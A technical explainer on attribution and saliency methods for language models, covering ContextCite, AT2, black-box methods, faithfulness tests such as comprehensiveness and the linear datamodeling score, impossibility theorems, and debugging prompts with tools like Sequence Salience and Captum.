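A surrogate model is a simple formula that predicts how removing parts of the input changes a model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin popularised this approach in 2016 with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits the formula to altered versions of a single input. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies the same idea to the documents supplied with a question.

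ContextCite first splits the documents into sentences and removes each one with a probability of one half. It records the probability p that the model would still produce the original answer, or one chosen statement from it, and repeats this for other random removals (ablations). It then converts each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which suit a linear formula better because they have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the documents contain three sentences, A, B and C, and four ablations give these results:

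| Sentences kept | Probability of original answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.27 | −1 |
| None | 0.12 | −2 |

The linear formula that fits all four rows is −2 + 3A + 1B + 0C, where each letter is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if not. The coefficients 3, 1 and 0 are the attribution scores.

With 98 sentences, an ordinary linear fit would need at least 99 ablations. ContextCite needs far fewer because most statements depend on only a few sentences. It uses LASSO, a fitting method that leaves a coefficient at zero unless changing it clearly improves the fit. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations of a 98-sentence text were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms and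 average attention at predicting the effects of real ablations. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini.

A linear surrogate detects redundant evidence but cannot represent the overlap, because it adds the effect of each phrase separately. If either "lawyer" or "Palm Coast" is enough to make the model write "golf", a linear fit to the four probabilities gives each phrase a coefficient of 0.5, as the Shapley value does. But the fit predicts a probability of 1.25 with both phrases and 0.25 with neither, when the actual probabilities are 1 and 0.

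### Learning from ablations once

ContextCite has to run new ablations for every answer. AT2, a later method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, runs them on a set of training examples and uses the results to learn how informative each attention head is. The score of a sentence s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is the total attention weight that head h gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the output tokens, and θₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. Suppose sentence A has weights of 0.30 and 0.10 on two heads, while sentence B has 0.05 and 0.60. Averaging the heads ranks B first. But if the first head predicts the effects of ablation well and the second hardly at all, training might give them coefficients of 2.0 and 0.1. A then scores 0.61 and B scores 0.16.

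Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with ContextCite using two measures of how well scores predict the effects of real ablations, top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite run with a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. They also had the model answer again using only the highest-scoring passages. Selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than selecting them with ContextCite run with 32 ablations.

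AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass to attribute a new answer, while ContextCite takes at least 32 passes. Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 passes, so AT2 requires less total computation than ContextCite after about 2,000 answers. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned for a particular task. But AT2 has to learn a separate set for each language model, and it requires access to the attention weights.

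### Models reachable only through an API

When an API returns only text, the attribution scores depend on how the software compares answers. TokenSHAP's comparison of words can count a paraphrase as a change. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Comparing sentence embeddings, which represent meaning, can show that the two give the same advice. But two answers that differ in one crucial number may also get a high similarity score.

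The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the software often picks tokens at random. Rauba and colleagues address this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). It replaces one token in the prompt with another that has a similar embedding and collects many answers to both versions. It then measures how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the new ones. If the original answers have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, an average of 0.79 to the new ones suggests that the token has little effect, while 0.60 suggests a large effect. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference.

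Testing for statistical significance matters because a saliency map always marks some word as the most important, even if no word has a real effect. In a medical example, DBSA highlighted the five highest-scoring words in the prompt, but none had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's advice was stable, though collecting too few answers could produce the same result.

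The repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. With three replacements per token and 20 answers to each altered prompt, a 100-token prompt needs 6,000 answers. DBSA also measures how much the answer changes when a word is altered slightly, which differs from how much the word contributes to the answer. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" may change nothing even if the answer depends on the patient seeing a doctor. Because DBSA changes one token at a time, it can also miss redundant evidence, as leave-one-out does.

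A surrogate trained in advance avoids these repeated queries. Rezaee and colleagues collect prompts and answers from the target model and train a network to score how well they fit together, using mismatched pieces and other models' answers as counterexamples. A second, smaller network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given answer sentence well and leave out those that fit it badly. Training takes 20,000 queries, and the smaller network needs none afterwards. A text-only version of LIME takes up to 1,000 queries per prompt, and at that rate the surrogate needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

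LIME was more accurate than the surrogate. Rezaee and colleagues asked the target model to write biographies from lists of facts, then tested whether the sentences each method selected preserved a given statement better than the remaining sentences did. When a separate model judged whether the new text implied the statement, the difference for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.131 with LIME and 0.108 with the surrogate. When they measured similarity of meaning, the difference was 0.301 with LIME and 0.023 with the surrogate. Randomly selected sentences gave negative differences on both measures. The surrogate mainly learns which prompt and answer sentences tend to occur together, so Rezaee and colleagues describe its results as observational rather than causal.

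The table compares the cost of attributing one answer to a prompt of 98 sentences.

| Method | Runs to prepare | Runs per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | none | 98 | Probabilities or text |
| Exact Shapley values | none | about 3 × 10²⁹ | Probabilities or text |
| ContextCite | none | 32 or more | Probabilities |
| AT2 | 64,000 | less than the time of half a run | Attention weights |
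| Text-only LIME | none | 1,000 | Text |
| Surrogate of Rezaee and colleagues | 20,000 | none | Text |

### Prompts with holes

The main weakness of ablation is that a prompt with missing pieces is unlike the text the model was trained on. If the software removes "Dave" from the golf example, the first sentence has no subject. If it removes only "Palm", the place becomes "Coast, FL". A change in the output might then be due to the broken sentence rather than the lost information. Removing whole sentences usually does less damage, although a later "he" or "it" may no longer refer to anything.

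The methods that handle redundant evidence make this worse. Leave-one-out removes only one part of the prompt at a time, but Shapley values and random ablations require prompts with half or more of their parts missing. AT2 blocks attention to tokens instead of deleting them, but this is also unlike normal training, and any distortion it causes affects AT2's coefficients.

Another method is to replace words instead of removing them. Captum's tutorial replaces Palm Coast with Seattle and finds that Palm Coast makes golf more likely and hiking less likely than Seattle does. The result depends on the replacement, so the tutorial also averages over several names, cities and jobs. It changes the city and state together to avoid prompts about "Seattle, FL". Someone has to write the lists of replacements by hand, which is practical for a template that a company uses thousands of times but not for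 every new question.

ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, automates the replacements. It swaps tokens for plausible alternatives, measures how the probability of the next token changes, and combines the results of many trials. Chang and colleagues object that it explains only the next token, not a complete answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores also depend on how many tokens the user chooses to replace and how many trials to run.

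Shilpika and colleagues avoid those choices by averaging over every token in the vocabulary. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of one prompt token is

A = log( P(r | p) / Σₜ B(t) P(r | p with t) )

The sum covers every token t that could fill the position, including the original. B(t) is the probability of t given the rest of the prompt, before and after it. A language model predicts only forwards, so the method calculates B(t) from the probability of t given the preceding words and the probability of the following words once t is in place.

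Suppose only "lawyer", "doctor" and "teacher" could fill a position, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the response has a probability of 0.6 with "lawyer", 0.2 with "doctor" and 0.1 with "teacher". The weighted average is 0.38, so "lawyer" scores log(0.6 / 0.38), or 0.46. If the rest of the prompt instead makes "lawyer" 98% likely and the other two 1% each, the score falls to about 0.02, although changing the word to "doctor" would still cut the probability of the response from 0.6 to 0.2. The problem of redundant evidence remains, because a word that the model can predict from its surroundings scores close to zero even when it strongly affects the response.

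The calculation is also very slow, because a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces a million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest considering only the most likely replacements, but have not yet tested this. They applied the full method to seven prompts and eight small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. In most cases it did better than five other methods or came close, but seven prompts are too few to show that it is better in general. The method also needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, which companies' APIs often do not provide.

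Even replacements to which the model assigns a high probability can produce strange text. In one prompt, a Llama model's tokenizer split "Passage" into "Pass" and "age". The method gave "age" a negative score and identified "entence", the ending of "Sentence", as a more likely token. Replacing "age" with "entence" produced the non-word "Passentence", but the model's answer became more coherent.

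## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

Different saliency methods often highlight different words for the same answer, so a developer needs a way to tell which map to believe. Researchers test this by changing the model or the prompt and checking whether the map or the output changes as it should if the map is faithful.

### Sanity checks and disagreement between methods

A saliency map should at least depend on the model it explains. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. If a map barely changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned. The gradient of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), which changes with the weights, so it passes. A second check compares maps from the original model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature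 Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the methods that failed, although they scored well on standard measures.

The results also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random model. Passing the checks is also weak evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass both and still not help with a particular task.

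Disagreement between methods does not by itself show that any of them is wrong, since they may measure different things, as leave-one-out and the Shapley value did in the golf example. But some disagreement comes from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for these with a classification task that uses artificial sequences of full stops and commas. The sequences have no meaning, so meaning can't be the reason if a method consistently gives high scores to commas or to the first few positions. The paper compares six methods on two classifiers and argues that such biases can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed.

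### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the linear datamodeling score

Most tests of faithfulness remove the tokens that a map marks as important and measure the effect. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets and measures for explanations of language-processing systems, introduced two versions. Let p(x) be the probability of the original output given the full input x, and let T be the set of highest-scoring tokens.

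comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without T)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(T alone)

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the output's probability falls a lot when the important words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning it falls little when only those words are kept. For the answer "The cat.", the top word in the map was "cat", and removing it lowered the probability from 0.659 to 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.61. If the word "cat" alone gave a probability of 0.50, sufficiency would be 0.16.

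Negative scores complicate the choice of T. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) ranks words by the absolute value of their scores. In the toy example, this would put "ball" (−0.24) above "chased" (0.21). Removing "ball" makes "cat" more likely, so including it in T could reduce the map's comprehensiveness even if its score is accurate.

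Cohen-Wang and colleagues use logarithms instead, which suit long answers because the probability of any exact long text is tiny. For an answer Y, an input X and the k highest-scoring parts of the input,

top-k drop = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k parts)

If the probability of an answer falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, comprehensiveness is only 0.0009, but the top-k drop is 2.3.

All three measures depend only on which parts come top. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the rest of the map as well. The software removes random sets of sentences and records the probability of the original answer each time. It also adds up the attribution scores of the sentences that remain, which serves as the map's prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities:

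LDS = ρ( actual probabilities, sums of the remaining scores )

The table reuses the four ablations from the ContextCite example. One map gives sentences A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 0, while a second map swaps the scores of A and B.

| Sentences kept | Actual probability | Prediction of first map | Prediction of second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 3 | 1 |
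| B and C | 0.27 | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| LDS | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The second map ranks the wrong sentence as most important and still gets 0.8, so a fair test needs many more ablations than four. The LDS also does not measure the size of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would leave it unchanged.

### What else affects the results

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores depend on the model as well as the map. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this with four small models whose true attribution scores are known. It averages each measure over different numbers of removed words and calculates the lowest and highest values that any map could get. The range is 0.325 to 0.6 for one model and 0.65 to 0.925 for another, so a score of 0.6 would be the best possible for the first but below the minimum for the second. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that every model has the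 same limits.

Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* compared two ways of using each of five attribution methods. One attributed the answer directly to the prompt, and the other traced influence through the model's own reasoning. On two datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, tracing did better in all 40 tests, by 11% on average. The tests are not independent, though, because they share the same questions and models.

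A model's memory can also hide the effect of removing part of the input. Rezaee and colleagues found that removal had only a limited effect for every method they tried.

Methods that work by removal also tend to score better on removal tests. Trinh and colleagues note that the top-k drop for a single passage measures almost the same thing as leave-one-out, and that the LDS is close to what ContextCite fits. With Qwen 3 8B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.96 on one question-answering dataset, compared with 0.76 for TracLLM, a method that searches long prompts for influential passages. Trinh and colleagues then used a measure based on correct answers to multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. It combines how much of the full text's benefit remains when only the top passage is kept with how much is lost when that passage is removed. On this measure, TracLLM scored 0.62 and ContextCite 0.33.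 The two results come from different datasets, so the choice of questions may explain part of the reversal.

In another experiment, Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the passages in advance, so that the models could recall the same facts from memory. The methods then ranked the passages quite differently, with an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 out of 1 between the old and new rankings. They count this as a failure because the passages still contain the same knowledge, but it is a failure only if the score is supposed to show what a passage could contribute. If a model no longer needs a passage, a lower score may correctly describe the passage's actual influence.

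The altered prompts may also be unlike the text the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: its scores must predict the effects of a stated kind of change to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the altered inputs must be of a kind found in the model's training data. It argues that gradient methods fail the first condition and ablation methods fail the second. The second objection also applies to removal tests, such as the one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which replaces the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros. Ordinary text does not produce such embeddings.

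### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan, who introduced ReAGent, proposed a gentler test in 2024. The software keeps or zeroes each token at random, using its attribution score sᵢ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability. It then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, p′) = √( ½ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)² )

This is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Let H₀ be the distance when every token is zero, H₁ the distance when token i survives with probability sᵢ, and H₂ the distance when it survives with probability 1 − sᵢ. Then

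soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H₁) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H₂ / H₀

Higher is better for both, so this version of sufficiency runs in the opposite direction from the original.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this test. A method that assigns higher scores on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test, and a model given more words tends to produce an output closer to the original. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and got 0.138.

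Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same average share of words, π. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The second scores are the squares of the first, but the original test would keep 1.5 words on average with the first set and 1.07 with the second. For π = 0.5, the correction leaves the first set unchanged and takes the square root of each score in the second, which makes the two sets identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

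After the correction, no method was clearly best on sufficiency. Huang and Chan tested eight methods with a Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets. With each model, seven of the eight methods had average scores within 0.02 of one another. All eight beat random scores on average. But on the dataset whose curves they examined, most beat them only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needs that much context or whether the methods rank the top words badly.

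On comprehensiveness, random scores did better on average than three of the eight methods with one model and two of the eight with the other. Grad-ELLM came first on this measure, but with one of the models its lead came from a single dataset, BoolQ, where scores were several times higher than elsewhere. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, compared with 0.57 for raw attention.

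The corrected test still zeroes embeddings, so the altered input remains unnatural. In the main version, the model also recalculates its attention after words are removed, and may use words it ignored before. That version therefore shows which words the model could use. To get closer to which words it did use, Huang and Chan describe a second version that freezes the original attention weights.

### A secret message in irrelevant text

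Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, designed prompts for which they considered the right map to be known. Each prompt begins with instructions for a chatbot, followed by a long irrelevant text, such as an essay about a weekend on an island off Maine. Somewhere in the essay is a sentence giving the password to an invented place called Hagazin as "Yin". The prompt ends by asking for the password. After checking that the model answers correctly, the software computes attribution scores for the word "Yin". Zhang and colleagues measure the share of the total that falls on the instructions, the secret message and the question:

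hit ratio = score on relevant tokens / score on all tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods on Llama-2-7B, moving the message to different depths in the text. They included AtMan, which suppresses the attention paid to a token and measures the effect, and TDD (Token Distribution Dynamics), which examines which output words each token's internal representation points towards. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the total score fell on the irrelevant text. With two other models and prompts of 10,000 tokens, that share was over 94% for every existing method in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that popular saliency tools can be actively misleading on long prompts.

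The hit ratio makes methods look especially bad on long prompts, because it adds up the scores of all the irrelevant tokens. If a prompt has 100 relevant and 3,900 irrelevant tokens, and a method scores each irrelevant token only 1/39 as high as a relevant one, the irrelevant tokens together receive the same total score as the relevant ones (3,900 × 1/39 = 100). The hit ratio is then 50%, even though the relevant words would stand out sharply on a saliency map.

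The published figures allow a fairer comparison. If h is the hit ratio and r is the share of tokens that are relevant, the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one is

contrast = [ h / (1 − h) ] × [ (1 − r) / r ]

The table shows this formula applied to the results for Llama-2-7B. It includes Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization, but omits the seventh method, attention rollout, for which they give no exact figures.

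| Method | Hit ratio at 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio at 4,000 tokens | Contrast at 1,000 tokens | Contrast at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
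| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

For the two gradient methods, the fall in hit ratio reflects a real failure, since at 4,000 tokens they hardly distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. For AT2 and TokenSHAP, the hit ratio falls because there is more irrelevant text, while the contrast rises slightly. With a Mistral model, AT2's contrast grows from 3.3 at 1,000 tokens to 8.2 at 10,000. A low hit ratio still matters for a display that adds up scores by paragraph, because a long irrelevant paragraph can then outrank the secret message.

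The hit ratio can also be too high. It counts every token in the instructions and the question as relevant, so a method that put its entire score on the last few words of the prompt would get 100% without finding the password.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the essay has no influence on the answer, but they did not test this. The model does not need the essay to find the password, but it could still make "Yin" somewhat more or less likely, for instance by making the message harder to find. In their follow-up, models given a prompt with three conflicting passwords consistently preferred the first, which suggests that position matters. To test the assumption, researchers could delete parts of the essay and record how the probability of "Yin" changes. If it changes, some of the score assigned to the essay is correct.

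### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each input token a number αᵢ, which the software adds to the model's query-key comparisons for that token in every layer and head. A positive number makes the model attend to the token more. The software then adjusts these numbers to minimise

L(α) = −log p(target | input, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

The first term falls as the target word becomes more likely. The function σ converts each αᵢ to a value between 0 and 1, so the second term penalises raising attention to many tokens at once. λ sets how strong that penalty is. The final values of αᵢ are the attribution scores.

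Attention Bias Optimization roughly doubled the best existing hit ratio at 1,000 tokens and nearly tripled it at 4,000. At 10,000 tokens, about 85% of its score still fell on irrelevant text. Part of the gain may come from its penalty on scattered scores, which applies even when the model's real influences are scattered. The method also finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, and these may differ from the tokens that produced the original answer. Each map takes 50 to 200 optimisation steps, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs.

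In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked models questions about what remained. This test does not depend on labelling text as relevant or irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-14B answered correctly.

| Scores used to choose deletions | Half deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
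| Gradient norm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

Attention Bias Optimization has a clear advantage when only a small part of the document is kept. Even the gradient norm, which had one of the lowest hit ratios, did almost as well when half the tokens were deleted. A method can therefore be good enough for discarding useless text but poor at identifying the few words that matter most.

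### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better tests might eventually identify the best method, but some questions about a model cannot be answered with certain kinds of map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that meet two conditions. A feature is any part of the input, such as a pixel or an applicant's income.

The first condition, completeness, is that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The second, linearity, is that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must be the same as if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both.

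An attribution score that satisfies completeness may not show whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, and that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.5. Completeness then requires a score of 0.5, however the output changes between those points. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 0.5, while another's might climb to 0.8 at x = 0.6 and then fall to 0.5 at x = 1. If these trends continue past x = 1, a small increase in x would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

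Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the current input and any attribution score, they construct a model that has both, by bending the function somewhere else. Now imagine a rule that looks only at the score and chooses between two possible behaviours. Let sensitivity and specificity be its chances of being right under each behaviour, for the least favourable model. The main theorem states that

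sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem requires a family of models flexible enough to include the constructed ones, and a baseline that extends beyond the small region the user is asking about. Ordinary neural networks meet the first condition.

This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but not that training usually produces them. To study the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues use the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the score disagrees with the true slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments.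 Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

None of these experiments used a language model. The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as leave-one-out and the gradient norm, which may still be unreliable. It concerns small changes to a feature, whereas someone editing a prompt usually wants to know what removing a whole word or sentence would do.

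### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs chosen to find out. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether a 5% change to any of ten pixels can shift the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

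Questions about prompts often take much less work to answer, because a developer can delete a sentence and run the model again, using a saliency map to choose which sentences to try first.

Tan and colleagues tested maps on a task of this kind. They took 60 cases in which a model had failed, altered the highest-scoring tokens, and checked whether the failure went away. With two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, every failure went away, after changes to an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens respectively. With a plain gradient method, some failures remained. The comparison did not include randomly chosen tokens, so it does not show how many failures would have gone away whichever tokens were changed.

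## Debugging prompts and model failures with attribution

A saliency map is more helpful for repairing a prompt when the fault lies in the prompt and the developer can easily tell from the shaded words what to change.

### A session in Sequence Salience

Sequence Salience, the display by Tenney and colleagues, runs inside the Learning Interpretability Tool, an open-source program that lets developers edit and rerun a prompt beside its saliency map. In their case of the diner who cannot eat eggs, the prompt gives Gemma, a family of small Google models, an instruction and three worked examples. Each example has five lines: the diner's likes, the diner's dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. Gemma correctly describes quiche Lorraine as a tart with cheese and eggs, but then writes "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

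The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* demonstrates the search for the fault. The developer clicks on Gemma's recommendation to make it the target. The software scores every earlier token and adds up the scores by paragraph, so each worked example gets a single score. The onion soup example scores highest of the three.

The developer then scores sentences instead of paragraphs. The opening instruction now has the highest score, followed by the analysis lines of the examples. The highest-scoring analysis, for onion soup, is correct that the diner dislikes onions, but the recommendation below it is to try the soup anyway. The developer corrects that recommendation and runs the prompt again, and Gemma now gives the right advice about the quiche.

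The most strongly shaded example line was the correct one just above the faulty line, and the developer found the mistake by reading on. *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process* (2024) points out that in natural prompts it is hard even to define which example gave the model the most information about its task. The rerun is therefore better evidence than the map that the onion soup example caused the error.

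Adding up word scores by sentence can hide influence. Suppose gradient times input gives one word in a sentence a score of +0.4 and another −0.4. The two cancel, and the sentence scores 0, the same as a sentence with no influence. Gradient norms cannot cancel this way. A developer can check for the problem by switching back to word-level scores.

The tutorial has two more cases. In one, the developer adds a principle that recommendations should be clear about dietary restrictions, and later moves it from before the examples to after them. In the other, Gemma has to subtract $105 in costs from a snack booth's takings of $1,000. It sets up the subtraction correctly but answers $995 instead of $895. The developer suspects calculator notes in the text are distracting the model, and removes them.

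| Edit | Effect on the map | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the onion soup recommendation | Largely the same | Wrong answer becomes right |
| Move the principle | Influence spreads across more lines | Similar advice, in fewer words |
| Remove the calculator notes | Influence concentrates on the relevant numbers | Still wrong |

The attribution map barely changed when the answer improved, and it looked more sensible even though the answer was still wrong in another case. A developer therefore has to judge a prompt edit by the new output rather than the map.

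### Inseq and Captum

Sequence Salience suits someone working on one prompt by hand. For larger jobs, developers can call attribution methods from their own programs. Inseq, a library Sarti and colleagues released in 2023, applies these methods to models that generate text. It returns a table of scores, with input tokens along one side and output tokens along the other, and developers can use it to apply several methods to the same answer. Bau Lab teaches Inseq alongside the methods.

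Captum gives a developer more control over what counts as one part of the prompt, which can be a whole worked example as well as a name or city. In Captum's tutorial, Llama 2 has to label a favourable film review as positive or negative after reading four labelled examples. The attribution scores show that all four examples made the correct label less likely, even the positive one. Three of the four were negative, so an obvious next step would be to balance them and rerun the prompt.

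Some attribution maps don't show how to edit the prompt. For example, when the tutorial applies integrated gradients to the prompt about Dave, the lawyer in Palm Coast, the word "lives" has the most influence on his predicted hobbies.

### Failures on standard benchmarks

The tutorials use hand-picked cases, so they cannot show how often attribution helps. Tan and colleagues tried it on 926 failures from four standard tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. GAIA2 tests assistants that use simulated apps, with prompts that average 12,374 tokens. MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming tasks. The GAIA2 failures came from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the rest came from one with 0.6 billion. Both are far smaller than today's leading models.

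Tan and colleagues explained the difference between two logits, so each failure needed a wrong token and a better alternative. They chose these in three steps:

1. Four large language models each named the first token at which the answer went wrong. If at least two agreed, human annotators checked the choice.
2. The researchers looked for an alternative among the model's ten most likely tokens at that point, then among those of a larger model, and finally by hand. The alternative had to put the answer back on a correct course.
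3. They kept the case only if the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the alternative's.

Most failures were excluded from the analysis. On IFEval and GAIA2, the main reason was the lack of a suitable alternative token, which excluded 67.3% and 68% of failures respectively. On EvalPlus, 43.3% of failures had no identifiable first wrong token. A badly planned program may not go wrong at any single token. The remaining failures are those that one different token would have prevented, and this kind of attribution is most likely to work on them.

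Two of the researchers then judged whether a heatmap of the prompt made the cause of each failure clear. When it did not, they examined an attribution graph, which traces how influence passes from token to token through the model's layers. The heatmap was enough for most of the GAIA2 cases and for 34 of 57 cases (60%) from the other three tests.

The next table shows roughly how many failures the two displays explained together. The last column is approximate because the counts in the fourth column come from checks on whether the two researchers agreed, and those checks covered only some of the cases.

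| Test | Failures | Suitable for analysis | Explained by heatmap or graph | Share of all failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 | 18% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | more than half | 9% to 17% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 | 13% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 24 of 34 | 14% |

Across all four tests, this is 13% to 16% of failures. Neither the heatmap nor the graph explained 3 of the 21 IFEval cases, 10 of the 34 EvalPlus cases and 11 of the 16 MATH cases. The graph seems to have explained few failures that the heatmap did not, although the researchers were still settling their definitions when they made some of these counts.

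### What the explained failures looked like

In one IFEval case, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have avoided the error. In a model that follows the instruction, the word "commas" should have a negative score because it should make a comma less likely. It had a negative score in a 4-billion-parameter version but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues call this failure underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four tests. A plain gradient map of the same error highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which would have pointed a developer to the wrong part of the prompt.

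In an EvalPlus case, the model did the opposite and relied too much on an irrelevant token. The task was to list the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which could come in either order, so the loop should have started from the smaller number. The model started it from a. The heatmap showed strong influence from the "(a" in the function's first line. That token had much less influence in an 8-billion-parameter model.

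The graph helped with a prompt that asked the model to repeat a request for names for a tonic and then answer it in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", the next word in the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. The heatmap showed evidence for both tokens but did not explain why "First" was about 190 times as likely. In the graph, support for the bracket jumped at layer 16 and briefly overtook support for "First", but "First" gained more support in later layers. The graph adds detail about the failure but does not show what to change in the prompt.

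Neither display explained why a model that had written 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4 gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1 (the correct value is about 1.415). The prompt contained the right numbers and the error arose in the model's arithmetic, so a map of the prompt revealed little about the cause.

### How far to trust these explanations

The researchers counted a failure as explained if they found the display convincing, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Before discussing their definitions, they gave the same verdict on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases.

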